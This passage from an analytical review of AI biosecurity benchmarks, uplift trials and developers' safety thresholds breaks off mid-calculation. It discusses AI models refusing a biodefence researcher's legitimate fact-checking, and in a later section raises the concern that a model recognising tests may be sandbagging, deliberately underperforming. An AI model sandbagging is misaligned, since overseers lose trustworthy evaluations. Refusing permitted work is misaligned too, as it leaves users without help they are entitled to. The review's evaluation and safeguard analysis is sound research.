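Someone who guesses at random on a five-statement question has a 1 in 32 chance of being right, or about 3%. On a question with four options and one correct answer, such as those in WMDP, the chance is 25%. A score of 22% is therefore slightly worse than guessing on a four-option test, but about seven times the guessing rate on a five-statement test. The probability of getting 22 or more out of 100 five-statement questions right by luck is less than one in a billion.

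A simple correction makes scores from the two formats easier to compare. If a person knows the answers to some questions and guesses the rest, then

Share known = (score − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

A score of 40% implies that the person knew about 20% of the answers on a four-option test but about 38% on a five-statement test.

However, people rarely know everything or nothing about a question. If someone instead judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, they get the whole question right with probability *p*⁵. Accuracy of 74% per statement gives a score of about 22%, and 90% gives about 59%. The format therefore separates good from very good performance more clearly than a four-option test can, but it also makes the difference look larger, so a score nearly three times as high as the experts' does not mean nearly three times as much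 knowledge.

### Models overtake the experts

When Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced the VCT in April 2025, the best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, answered only 43.8% of the questions correctly, but it outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields.

Other comparisons that year had similar results. Lennart Justen tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks and found that the best matched or exceeded experts on several, including the biology part of WMDP. Ho and Berg combined Justen's results with others and showed that most models scored below the expert baselines in early 2023, while the best scored clearly above them by mid-2025. *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Sunishchal Dev and colleagues at RAND, compared frontier models across a broad set of biology benchmarks and found that leading models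 outscored experts on a range of them.

These comparisons agree, so the high scores are unlikely to be an accident of one team's methods. The agreement is weaker evidence that the tests measure the right thing, because the comparisons drew on many of the same public questions. If WMDP is too much like a quiz, every comparison that uses it has that flaw.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found mixed results in its December 2025 trends report. Models had surpassed experts on open-ended questions, which require a written answer rather than a choice from a list, but they struggled to complete a whole biological design task. The first result is evidence that models can do more than recognise the right option. The second shows that good answers to separate questions do not guarantee that a model can complete a whole task.

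Scores have continued to rise since then. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) gave OpenAI's latest flagship model a score of about 61% on the VCT, roughly three percentage points higher than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored similarly. The table compares these results with random guessing, using the five-statement calculation.

| Who answered | VCT score | Accuracy per statement that would produce it |
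|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 3% | 50% |
| Virologists in their own fields | 22.1% | 74% |
| OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) | 43.8% | 85% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | about 61% | 91% |

The last column is only a guide, because one misunderstanding often leads to several mistakes in the same question. When that happens, the true accuracy per statement would be somewhat lower than the table suggests. The expert figure also varies slightly with the questions included. It is 21.6% for the full test in SecureBio's newest chart, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21.1% for the questions without images. These differences don't change the conclusion that recent models score far above the specialists who took the test.

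Progress was less even on SecureBio's other benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra improved modestly on a test about human pathogens but did worse than earlier models on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio described the changes as mixed and did not find a distinct jump in biological ability. It still placed the model far above the median expert on all of its knowledge benchmarks. SecureBio concluded more broadly from its public dashboard, which covers models from nine companies over more than three years, that frontier models have surpassed expert baselines and are still improving.

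### Refused questions

SecureBio leaves refused questions out of these scores. For example, a model that refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 48 of the other 80 right has a corrected score of 60%, although a user would have received only 48 correct answers. If the model tends to refuse the hardest questions, its corrected score will also be higher than if it had answered every question.

SecureBio notes that the corrected score measures performance on the questions a model answered, not the help that users get from the public product. The difference can be large even for people with legitimate reasons to ask. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, tried to use AI agents to check the facts in a review of biosecurity benchmarks. Nearly every model refused at some point, and he eventually checked the facts by hand.

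### From a score to an estimate of risk

Turner's review is largely about how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk. In the post that introduces it, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) identifies two things to examine: what the tests measure and how that relates to the danger people care about.

A score of 61% means that a model answered 61% of a particular set of questions correctly. An estimate of risk would also have to cover the other conditions for an attack, such as intent and laboratory skill, which a benchmark does not measure. There is no agreed way to convert a benchmark score into an estimate of risk.

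Ho and Berg argue, as Li and colleagues had for WMDP, that a low score is still good evidence of little added risk, but a high score is ambiguous. They thought that scores above the expert baseline on the VCT gave particular support to the claim that models could help amateurs, because the test is difficult and focuses on practical knowledge. But they were still sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions in general.

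Brent and McKelvey worry about the opposite problem, that inadequate benchmarks could create a false sense of security. The two positions are compatible. A low score is reassuring only if the questions cover the knowledge that matters and the testers have obtained the model's best performance, which is the purpose of elicitation. A model may do badly because it refuses to answer, it lacks a search tool that real users would have, or the testers phrased their requests badly.

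### Leaked and familiar questions

A high score may also be misleading if the model saw the test during training. Public questions can end up in the training data with their answers, and a model can then repeat an answer without being able to solve a similar problem. WMDP is especially exposed to this because Li and colleagues published all the questions except those they considered too sensitive.

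One remedy is to keep writing new questions. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) presents a benchmark that draws its questions automatically from the latest biology papers. The models tested were good at retrieving and reasoning about established knowledge, but had much more difficulty with findings published after their training data ended.

This shows that models rely heavily on knowledge that someone has already written down. It does not prove that leaks had inflated their scores on older benchmarks, since a biologist who has not read a new paper may also be unable to work out what it found. The models' reliance on written knowledge is only partly reassuring about misuse, because a novice might benefit a great deal from obscure facts already in print.

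Private tests protect better against memorisation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so no model could have memorised them from published papers. The model received a description of each experiment and a hypothesis, then estimated how likely the experiment was to support it. With only 21 results, a few lucky or unlucky predictions would noticeably change the outcome.

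Models can also do well on a question they have never seen by exploiting the way it was written. For example, if the true statements tend to be longer and more carefully qualified than the false ones, a model could pick them out without knowing any virology. SecureBio has updated the VCT to make it more resistant to such shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which suggests that the shortcuts the update removed explain little of its score on the old version.

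### Tests that have become too easy

Another problem is saturation, which occurs when the best models score so close to a benchmark's maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In June 2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, but not the VCT. The practical maximum may also be below 100%. Justen found that scores on some benchmarks, including WMDP's biology questions, had levelled off well below 100%, and suspected errors in the questions or the official answers. A more knowledgeable model may even lose points where the official answer is wrong.

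Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied saturation one task at a time. They used item response theory, a set of statistical methods that examiners also use for school and university tests. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The analyst estimates all three from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

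Suppose that *a* is 1, an older model has an ability of 3, and a new one has an ability of 4. On an easy question with a difficulty of 0, the older model has a 95% chance of answering correctly and the newer one 98%. On a hard question with a difficulty of 3, the chances are 50% and 73%. The same improvement in ability makes a much larger difference on the hard question, so a benchmark full of easy questions would make the two models look almost equal.

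Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in existing biology benchmarks no longer distinguish the best models from one another, though a smaller group still does. Newer models have improved mostly on difficult tasks that are theorised to be relevant to real risks. The analysis can't confirm that relevance, which remains a matter of expert judgement.

Benchmark makers can respond to saturation by writing harder tests. When Laurent and colleagues compared LAB-Bench with its successor, accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower on the new version, depending on the model and the type of task. They attribute the fall to more realistic conditions, in which models have to write their answers instead of choosing them and often have to find the relevant paper or open the relevant file themselves. Near-perfect scores on the original were therefore partly due to its format.

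### What "above expert level" means

A claim that a model outscores experts depends on how the experts were tested. Under a time limit, for example, a virologist may skip a question that they could have answered after another hour of reading. In a real laboratory, they could also ask a colleague, look through old notebooks or repeat the experiment with one change, which an ordinary written test doesn't allow, even with internet access.

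A model can recall material from thousands of papers almost immediately, so a short time limit favours it. This is a real advantage, since attackers could also value speed. But a baseline obtained under time pressure shows only what specialists can do quickly and alone, not all that they know or what a group of them could achieve together.

Specialisation also helps explain why experts averaged only 22.1% on questions about their own fields. A field can be broad, and whoever wrote a question may have learned the answer through years of work with a single technique. A model that beats nearly every virologist on such questions has unusually wide knowledge, but this does not show that it could replace any of them at work.

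Human scores on LAB-Bench should be interpreted with caution for similar reasons. Models have scored higher than humans on its most difficult molecular biology scenarios, but Laurent and colleagues repeat an earlier warning about how the humans were evaluated on those scenarios.

### Questions that a novice could not ask

Benchmark questions also differ from real requests for help because an expert has already done part of the work. The person who writes a troubleshooting question knows which details matter, describes them in the correct terms and supplies a clear image if one is needed. A novice may miss the important detail, describe it wrongly or not realize that the experiment has failed.

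An expert baker might ask why a loaf made with a certain flour has large holes under the crust and a dense layer at the bottom, while a beginner might say only that the bread tastes strange. A model that answers the expert's question perfectly might still fail to help the beginner, unless it asks for the missing details and the beginner can provide them.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a small company's benchmark unrelated to LAB-Bench, gives some idea of how much difference such preparation can make. It uses 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. For each one, the researchers gave an AI agent the records that existed at the time but withheld what the laboratory did next. The agent had to choose the next step without being told which evidence was important, and the researchers marked its answer against 20 to 22 criteria.

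GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, the best results among five agents. The agents were good at interpreting past experiments but rarely chose the right next experiment. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Benchmark questions written by experts often include this kind of hint by mentioning the right detail.

The benchmark is small, and each agent tried each task only once. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 34% to 48%. The criteria also reward agreement with one laboratory's decisions, even though other choices might sometimes have been equally good. Still, the result fits with evidence from real users. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that models frequently gave novices incorrect advice during a laboratory trial in 2025. Studies of people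 working with models are needed to determine how much of a model's knowledge reaches a novice.

### From questions to whole tasks

Newer benchmarks try to come closer to scientists' work, which usually involves many steps and so makes reliability much more important. If a task has ten steps and a model performs each one correctly 90% of the time, it will complete the task without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 95% per step, the figure is about 60%. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better, and one that builds on an early mistake may do worse. This helps explain why the AI Security Institute found models ahead of experts on questions but struggling with a complete design.

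In 2026, OpenAI researchers and the company Tacit Labs built a benchmark of realistic research work, for which experts wrote 750 tasks. In their paper, *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues criticise most biology benchmarks for asking narrow questions that test only knowledge, whereas real work is often ambiguous.

In November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, which focuses on more routine work. According to *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, the benchmark's 100 tasks test whether agents can interpret raw experimental data. Many older tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, but everyday laboratory work also produces failed experiments, unclear images and contradictory observations, and researchers have to decide which to trust.

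GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reported that models still fall short on these tasks and presented reliable laboratory assistance as a goal. The choice of material matters for biosecurity because a novice is much more likely to produce a confusing image than a publishable one. However, BioBasicsBench tests how an agent reads data that somebody else has collected, not whether a person could carry out the experiment or would follow the agent's advice.

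Some tests also simulate the laboratory. Turner describes an exploratory evaluation by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra worked on a proxy task with harmless organisms. The model had to design experiments, operate simulated instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance, on a project that would take several weeks in reality. The simulation was of an advanced, well-equipped facility that most would-be attackers would not have.

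Ability also varies between kinds of task. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to find out whether a version of the same model without safeguards would generate new ideas for biological threats in response to simple, open-ended requests. The experts reported that the model struggled to combine known concepts in creative or novel ways. Two people's judgement is limited evidence, but it concerns an ability that the VCT does not measure.

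More realistic tests are harder to interpret. Models' scores on a question set can be compared with those of specialists who answered the same questions. But for the simulated laboratory project, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have even an indicative threshold for concerning uplift.

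## From 2025: how AI developers turned test results into safeguards

Since 2023, the largest developers have published policies that link test results to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Without a threshold, a test result doesn't oblige a developer to act. The results for each model usually appear in its system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

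### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of the rule. The company names a threshold, such as being able to give significant help to people who want to make biological weapons, and then runs tests that a model below the threshold should fail. If a model clearly fails them, Anthropic can release it with ordinary protections. The company must add stronger protections if the model has reached the threshold or, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, if it has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

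Suppose a developer decides that a score below 50 on a test rules out the dangerous ability, while a score above 80 would be strong evidence of it. A model that scores 65 gets the stronger safeguards, even though nobody has shown it is dangerous.

A developer may therefore add safeguards because its tests are too easy, even if it hasn't shown that the model is over the threshold. Once a model gets nearly every question on a test right, the test can no longer show that the model is below the threshold, and the developer must find a harder test or add the safeguards. Developers faced this choice repeatedly in 2025, when the best models were outscoring experts on several public benchmarks.

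Companies initially set these policies for themselves. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from May 2025, pointed out that the policies were voluntary because the US had no binding rules for the most advanced models. Some states have since passed laws.

### Three companies' thresholds

In June 2025, Ho and Berg compared the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found them fairly similar in practice. Each company had a threshold for models that could meaningfully help people with few resources and a moderate scientific background. Anthropic and OpenAI also had a higher threshold for models that could help well-resourced experts. The table summarises the lower thresholds at that time.

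| Developer | Threshold | Who would receive the help | What the help would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN-3 | People or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining CBRN weapons and deploying them |
| OpenAI | High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with few resources | A substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties |

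The differences could matter in a borderline case. Anthropic's wording includes deployment, so a model that helped someone make a weapon but not use it might stay below the threshold. OpenAI's wording covers only creation, so a model might reach that threshold sooner.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also measured help against the tools available in 2021, whereas a typical uplift trial compares a model with the internet at the time of the trial. As search engines and free chatbots improve, the control group in such a trial performs better and the measured uplift shrinks, even if novices as a whole are becoming more capable. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but is hard to use in a trial, because nobody can give participants the internet of 2021.

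All three definitions use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantial" and give no number, so each company has to decide which test results meet its definition.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, it had released every model under ASL-2, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests and defending against opportunistic theft. That month, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

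Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that required the new protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that it had not. The company had clearly ruled out the danger for every previous model, but could no longer do so for Opus 4.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged that the model did not need ASL-3 protections but that one of its successors might. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began putting the standard in place at that point, before it had a model known to need it.

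Some of the new protections apply to conversations. Classifiers, which are separate AI programs, monitor requests and answers as they happen and block a narrow class of harmful material. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and uses the jailbreaks it discovers to train better classifiers. In effect, the company aimed these safeguards at uplift, meaning extended help with a whole sequence of tasks beyond what people could already do without language models. It was not trying to block single facts that anyone can look up.

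Other protections guard the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are a very large file, these limits give the company more time to notice a theft.

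Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions and need a moderate amount of extra computing. Biologists are probably the most likely to notice these mistaken blocks.

### The trial behind the decision

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the two models covers many kinds of biological test, including question sets, expert red-teaming and long written tasks in virology. The most direct evidence came from a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its usual safeguards.

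Plans scored an average of 25% in the control group, 42% among participants with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% among those with Claude Opus 4, about 2.5 times the control group's score. The gap between the two models fits Anthropic's decision to release them under different standards.

The card also contained a threshold for this particular trial. A total uplift of five times the control group's score would indicate "significant additional risk". Ho and Berg found this confusing, because five times 25% is 125%. If plans cannot score more than 100%, the largest possible ratio is

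100% ÷ 25% = 4

and no model could ever reach the threshold, however dangerous it was. The threshold would make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores or the rubric that graders used.

The card also expressed the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg suggested a formula that would connect the two figures:

Raw uplift = (score with the model − control score) ÷ score with the model

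A score five times the control group's gives a raw uplift of 1 − 1/5, or 0.8, and the result for Opus 4 is about 0.6. The formula makes the card internally consistent but does not remove the ceiling. Ho and Berg also thought that subtracting one score from the other would be a more natural definition.

Without knowing what a score of 100% means, an outsider cannot tell whether 2.5 was close to the danger threshold or far below it. Anthropic may well have been right that it could not rule out the danger, but readers had to take that judgement largely on trust.

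### Experts who gained and plans that still failed

Anthropic's red team had already reported a similar pattern in March 2025. It found that access to a model helped novices somewhat, but that even the highest-scoring plan contained critical mistakes that would make it fail in reality.

Later trials recruited people with doctoral-level training in biology, who matter more for the higher thresholds. In the trial for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, experts worked on a demanding written virology task. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. According to the system card, they made fewer critical errors than people using earlier models, but still enough that their protocols would not have worked.

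The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a trial with 33 participants. Experts with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

| Model | Participants | Internet only | With the model | Ratio of scores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Plan writers | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | Higher risk not ruled out |
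| Claude Opus 4.5 | Doctoral-level experts | – | – | 1.97 | Critical errors remained |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Doctoral-level experts | 37% | 64% | 1.7 | No plan fully viable |

The ratios fall from one row to the next, but the trials used different people and tasks, so the decline does not mean that newer models help less. A control group that scores 37% also leaves less room for a large ratio than one that scores 25%.

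These are also ratios of average scores, not success rates. A plan can earn most of the available points and still be useless because one step is missing. Suppose a plan has five essential steps, each with a probability of being right equal to the average score in the Mythos trial. The chance that all five are right is 0.64⁵, or about 11%, with the model and 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%, without it. The ratio of scores is 1.7, but the ratio of workable plans is about 15. With 15 essential steps, the chance is about 0.1% even with the model, and a small trial would almost certainly produce no workable plans in either group.

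Average scores could therefore rise whether the number of workable plans changed a lot or hardly at all. The graders' verdict narrows the possibilities only slightly, because even if all 33 participants had used the model and failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 9%.

Real attackers would not have to stop when a trial ends, which is another reason the verdicts are not simply reassuring.

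They could try a plan, see it fail and ask the model why, or recruit someone who knew the missing step. On the other hand, these participants only had to write plans, and a plan that graders accept on paper could still fail in the laboratory.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

In June 2025, two months after Anthropic made a similar decision, OpenAI warned that its next models would probably reach the "High" level in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, OpenAI explained that the abilities that make a model useful for biological research, such as reasoning about data and guiding experiments, could also help people misuse it.

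In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use a computer to complete tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes this decision as precautionary, since the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High.

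So neither company had proof that its model had crossed the threshold. They had been unable to rule it out, and news reports that a model "can help novices build bioweapons" wrongly presented this as a finding that it could.

OpenAI has kept the High classification since then, but its wording has changed. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, the company "decided to treat" the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, as it had with ChatGPT agent. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extends the same treatment to a family of three models, including the fastest and cheapest. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, which covers a specialised biology model, makes the firmer claim that results on OpenAI's evaluations met the threshold for High and fell below the next one, "Critical". Those results do not demonstrate that novices with the model can do what the threshold describes.

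### The case for acting on indirect evidence

Developers have a reasonable argument for adding safeguards before there is proof that a model helps people cause serious harm. Such proof might come too late, or only from experiments that nobody should run. Safeguards also take months to build and test, and Anthropic wrote that acting early had let it refine them before it needed them.

The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of safeguards, *L* the expected loss if a model that has crossed it goes without them, and *e* the share of that loss that the safeguards would prevent. Adding safeguards is worthwhile if

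*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that a harmful model would cause a loss 100 times the cost of the safeguards, and that the safeguards would prevent half of that loss. They are then worth adding if *p*, the probability that the model is harmful, is above 2%. A developer that is 90% sure its model is harmless should therefore still add them.

The argument's weakness is that, if *L* is large enough, it could justify almost any restriction on almost any model, because nobody can show that the probability *p* is exactly zero. Tests are supposed to prevent this by making some values of *p* more credible than others, so their quality matters even to people who accept the precautionary argument.

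SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends indirect tests on similar grounds. It responds to the objection that benchmarks do not measure the obstacles attackers really face and that only laboratory studies with people could settle the matter. SecureBio accepts that such studies would be the strongest evidence, but gives evaluations their own place in a hierarchy of evidence that has theoretical arguments as its first tier. SecureBio makes evaluations for a living, which is a reason for some caution, but it is right that they can be useful even when a laboratory study would be more conclusive.

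Peppin and colleagues were less willing to act on weak tests, and advised policymakers not to rely on or mandate assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour. The disagreement is partly about how easily a decision can be reversed. A company that adds a filter to its own product can quickly reverse the decision, as Anthropic reserved the right to do, but a government that requires every developer to run a poor test may find the requirement much harder to undo.

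### GPT-6.2, November 2026

In its newest system card, OpenAI applies the same framework to much more capable models. It determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the High threshold in biology and chemistry, but did not classify either as Critical. In the 2025 version of the framework, a model would be Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making one without human involvement.

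OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides its biological tests into those for High, those for Critical and "additional informational assessments". The informational assessments do not determine the model's classification, but several of them test abilities close to those that define Critical.

In one of them, the model predicts the outcomes of the 21 unpublished experiments. According to extracts that Turner published, the purpose is to explore whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses are worth testing. That skill would be valuable in legitimate science, where failed experiments take up most of the time, but it might also save a capable attacker some trial and error. Older benchmarks do not measure it, because an expert already knew the answers to their questions.

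If each experiment required a single yes-or-no prediction, a model that guessed would get 15 or more right about 4% of the time, so 15 is roughly the lowest score that would be significantly better than guessing. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would reach 15 only slightly more than half the time. Some of the results came from the same academic, so they may also be related. If most of the hypotheses turned out to be correct, a model could do well by always answering yes. OpenAI's test helps with this last problem by asking for a probability, so analysts can check whether the model was more confident about the hypotheses that the experiments supported.

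A second exploratory test requires the model to invent a method for a prediction task in computational biology. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. The test measures the method's accuracy on data the model has not seen and grades its novelty separately, which is useful because a method can have either quality without the other.

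Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory project is the closest of these tests to the second part of the Critical definition, because the model works without human help and must check its own initial findings. A simulation can test weeks of work quickly and safely, but it includes only the problems its designers thought of, and real instruments and living material also go wrong in other ways. OpenAI has set no threshold for the result, so even a perfect score would not trigger a safeguard under its rule.

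None of the three tests involves a human user, so none measures uplift. They may be better evidence of what an expert could delegate to a model than of what a novice could learn from one.

SecureBio also tested whether the model could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. A version without safeguards achieved 78% to 107% of the originally reported performance, depending on the task. This bears on the concern that language models will make specialised design tools easier to obtain, though rebuilding a tool is different from using it to make something.

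### Models that recognise a test

The rule assumes that a model does its best when a developer tests it, which has become less safe to assume. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews system cards in detail, noted that results had fallen slightly since the previous model on the High-level biology tests and risen slightly overall on the Critical-level ones. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz worried that the model might be sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could.

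The slip has little practical effect at the High level, because OpenAI already applies the safeguards for that level. At the Critical level, a low score is the evidence that a model does not need stronger safeguards, but it no longer shows this if the model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserved the Critical label in biology but was not confident.

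These biology results show no direct sign of sandbagging, and a slight drop has more ordinary explanations. SecureBio also found gains on some of its benchmarks and losses on others. Sandbagging is still a serious concern for any policy that treats failure on a test as proof that a model lacks the ability.

### What Epoch AI criticised

In 2025, Ho and Berg asked whether developers' tests measured the risk the companies cited. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, mainly because the tests offered only limited evidence for or against this.

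Part of the problem was the choice of tests. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They were the only tests that outsiders could easily compare between companies, but models had largely mastered them. Only Anthropic said it had run a written uplift trial on its current leading model.

Ho and Berg also considered two objections from sceptics that the tests did not fully address, which were the need for physical skill and the need for well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Neither objection entirely persuaded them, because virologists did not seem to regard physical skill as more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. But Ho and Berg thought trials in real laboratories were probably necessary to answer the sceptics.

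Even so, they judged that Anthropic had been "largely justified" in adding its protections. Their position is consistent because Anthropic's rule calls for protections when the evidence of safety is too weak to rely on, even if the evidence of danger is also weak.

### Undisclosed details and self-assessment

System cards omit many details that would help outsiders judge a test. Developers have good reason to withhold some of them, since a detailed rubric for a weapons plan would be a guide to writing one. Ho and Berg accepted this but pointed out that it cannot explain every omission. Publishing the highest possible score in a trial, or describing how hard testers tried to get a model's best performance, reveals nothing dangerous.

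Disclosure also varied widely between companies. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, with more than ten pages of description, and OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. None of the evaluations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta came with a clear threshold. Ho and Berg knew of no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Publishing even confusing thresholds lets outsiders criticise them, but it would be perverse if the most open company attracted the most criticism as a result.

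Developers also test their own models. A company that finds a dangerous ability has to pay for safeguards and may have to delay a product, so it has a reason to test less thoroughly or to interpret an ambiguous result generously. In 2025, companies added safeguards despite this incentive, which counts in their favour. Critics sometimes suspect the opposite motive, that companies warn about a model's dangers to advertise its power. Outsiders cannot confirm or rule out either suspicion without access to the models.

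SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. Its most important finding was that, with the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused one class of hazardous request that previous models had always refused. OpenAI supplied a corrected version, which refused every time. Versions with the full set of safeguards had always refused such requests.

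This is good evidence that outside testing can find important faults while there is still time to fix them. But this testing depends on the developer's cooperation, and less than three weeks is a short time to examine a model and far too short for a trial in which novices learn to do laboratory work. Anthropic said in its 2025 system card that it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that it had funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills.

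## The 2026 study of novices using models on biology tasks at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a model's knowledge reaches a novice by giving benchmark questions to novices with and without access to language models. They published the study in February 2026 and presented a version of it that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, says it ran the study with SecureBio and researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley.

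### Two groups of novices

The study had 57 participants. Ten of them had little or no science background, and most had studied subjects such as English, film, communications or psychology. They answered the questions in six of the eight task sets, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Each person was compared with themselves, so the result can't simply be due to one group having more able people. But someone who learned some biology from a model could use that knowledge on the next question they answered without a model, which would make the measured uplift too small.

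The other 47 had a background in science or technology and could program. They worked on the remaining two sets, a few long design and programming tasks, and each participant stayed in one condition. Because the two groups did different work, the study can't show whether people with some scientific training gain more from models than people with none. Chan and colleagues think those with training may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

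Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) question to 13 hours for the longest task. Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

Participants with models could choose among several that were current in mid-2025. They sent about a third of all messages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some participants had already worked on testing models or writing prompts, according to Scale Labs, so they may have been better at using chatbots than most novices.

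### Results by task set

After a statistical adjustment for variation in the data, the novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. Novices with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight task sets. The table gives figures for six of the sets. The experts could use the internet but not models.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Best model alone |
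|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | – |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

On the VCT, novices with only the internet did little better than the roughly 3% expected from random guessing. If all the questions had five statements and mistakes were independent, their score would correspond to judging 55% of statements correctly, compared with 77% for novices with models. The test's all-or-nothing marking therefore magnifies a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that gives partial credit, and participants with models were ahead on it at every checkpoint.

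On most task sets, participants with models scored higher the longer they worked, while the control group's scores hardly changed. Short trials may therefore underestimate what a user with more time can get from a model.

### An odds ratio in the headline

The study's abstract says that novices with models were "4.16 times more accurate" than the control group. But the paper itself labels the 95% confidence interval around that number, 2.63 to 6.87, as an interval for an odds ratio. Dividing one accuracy by the other gives a smaller figure:

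17% ÷ 5% = 3.4

The odds ratio divides the odds of a correct answer instead:

Odds with models = 0.17 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.205

Odds without models = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053

Odds ratio ≈ 0.205 ÷ 0.053 ≈ 3.9

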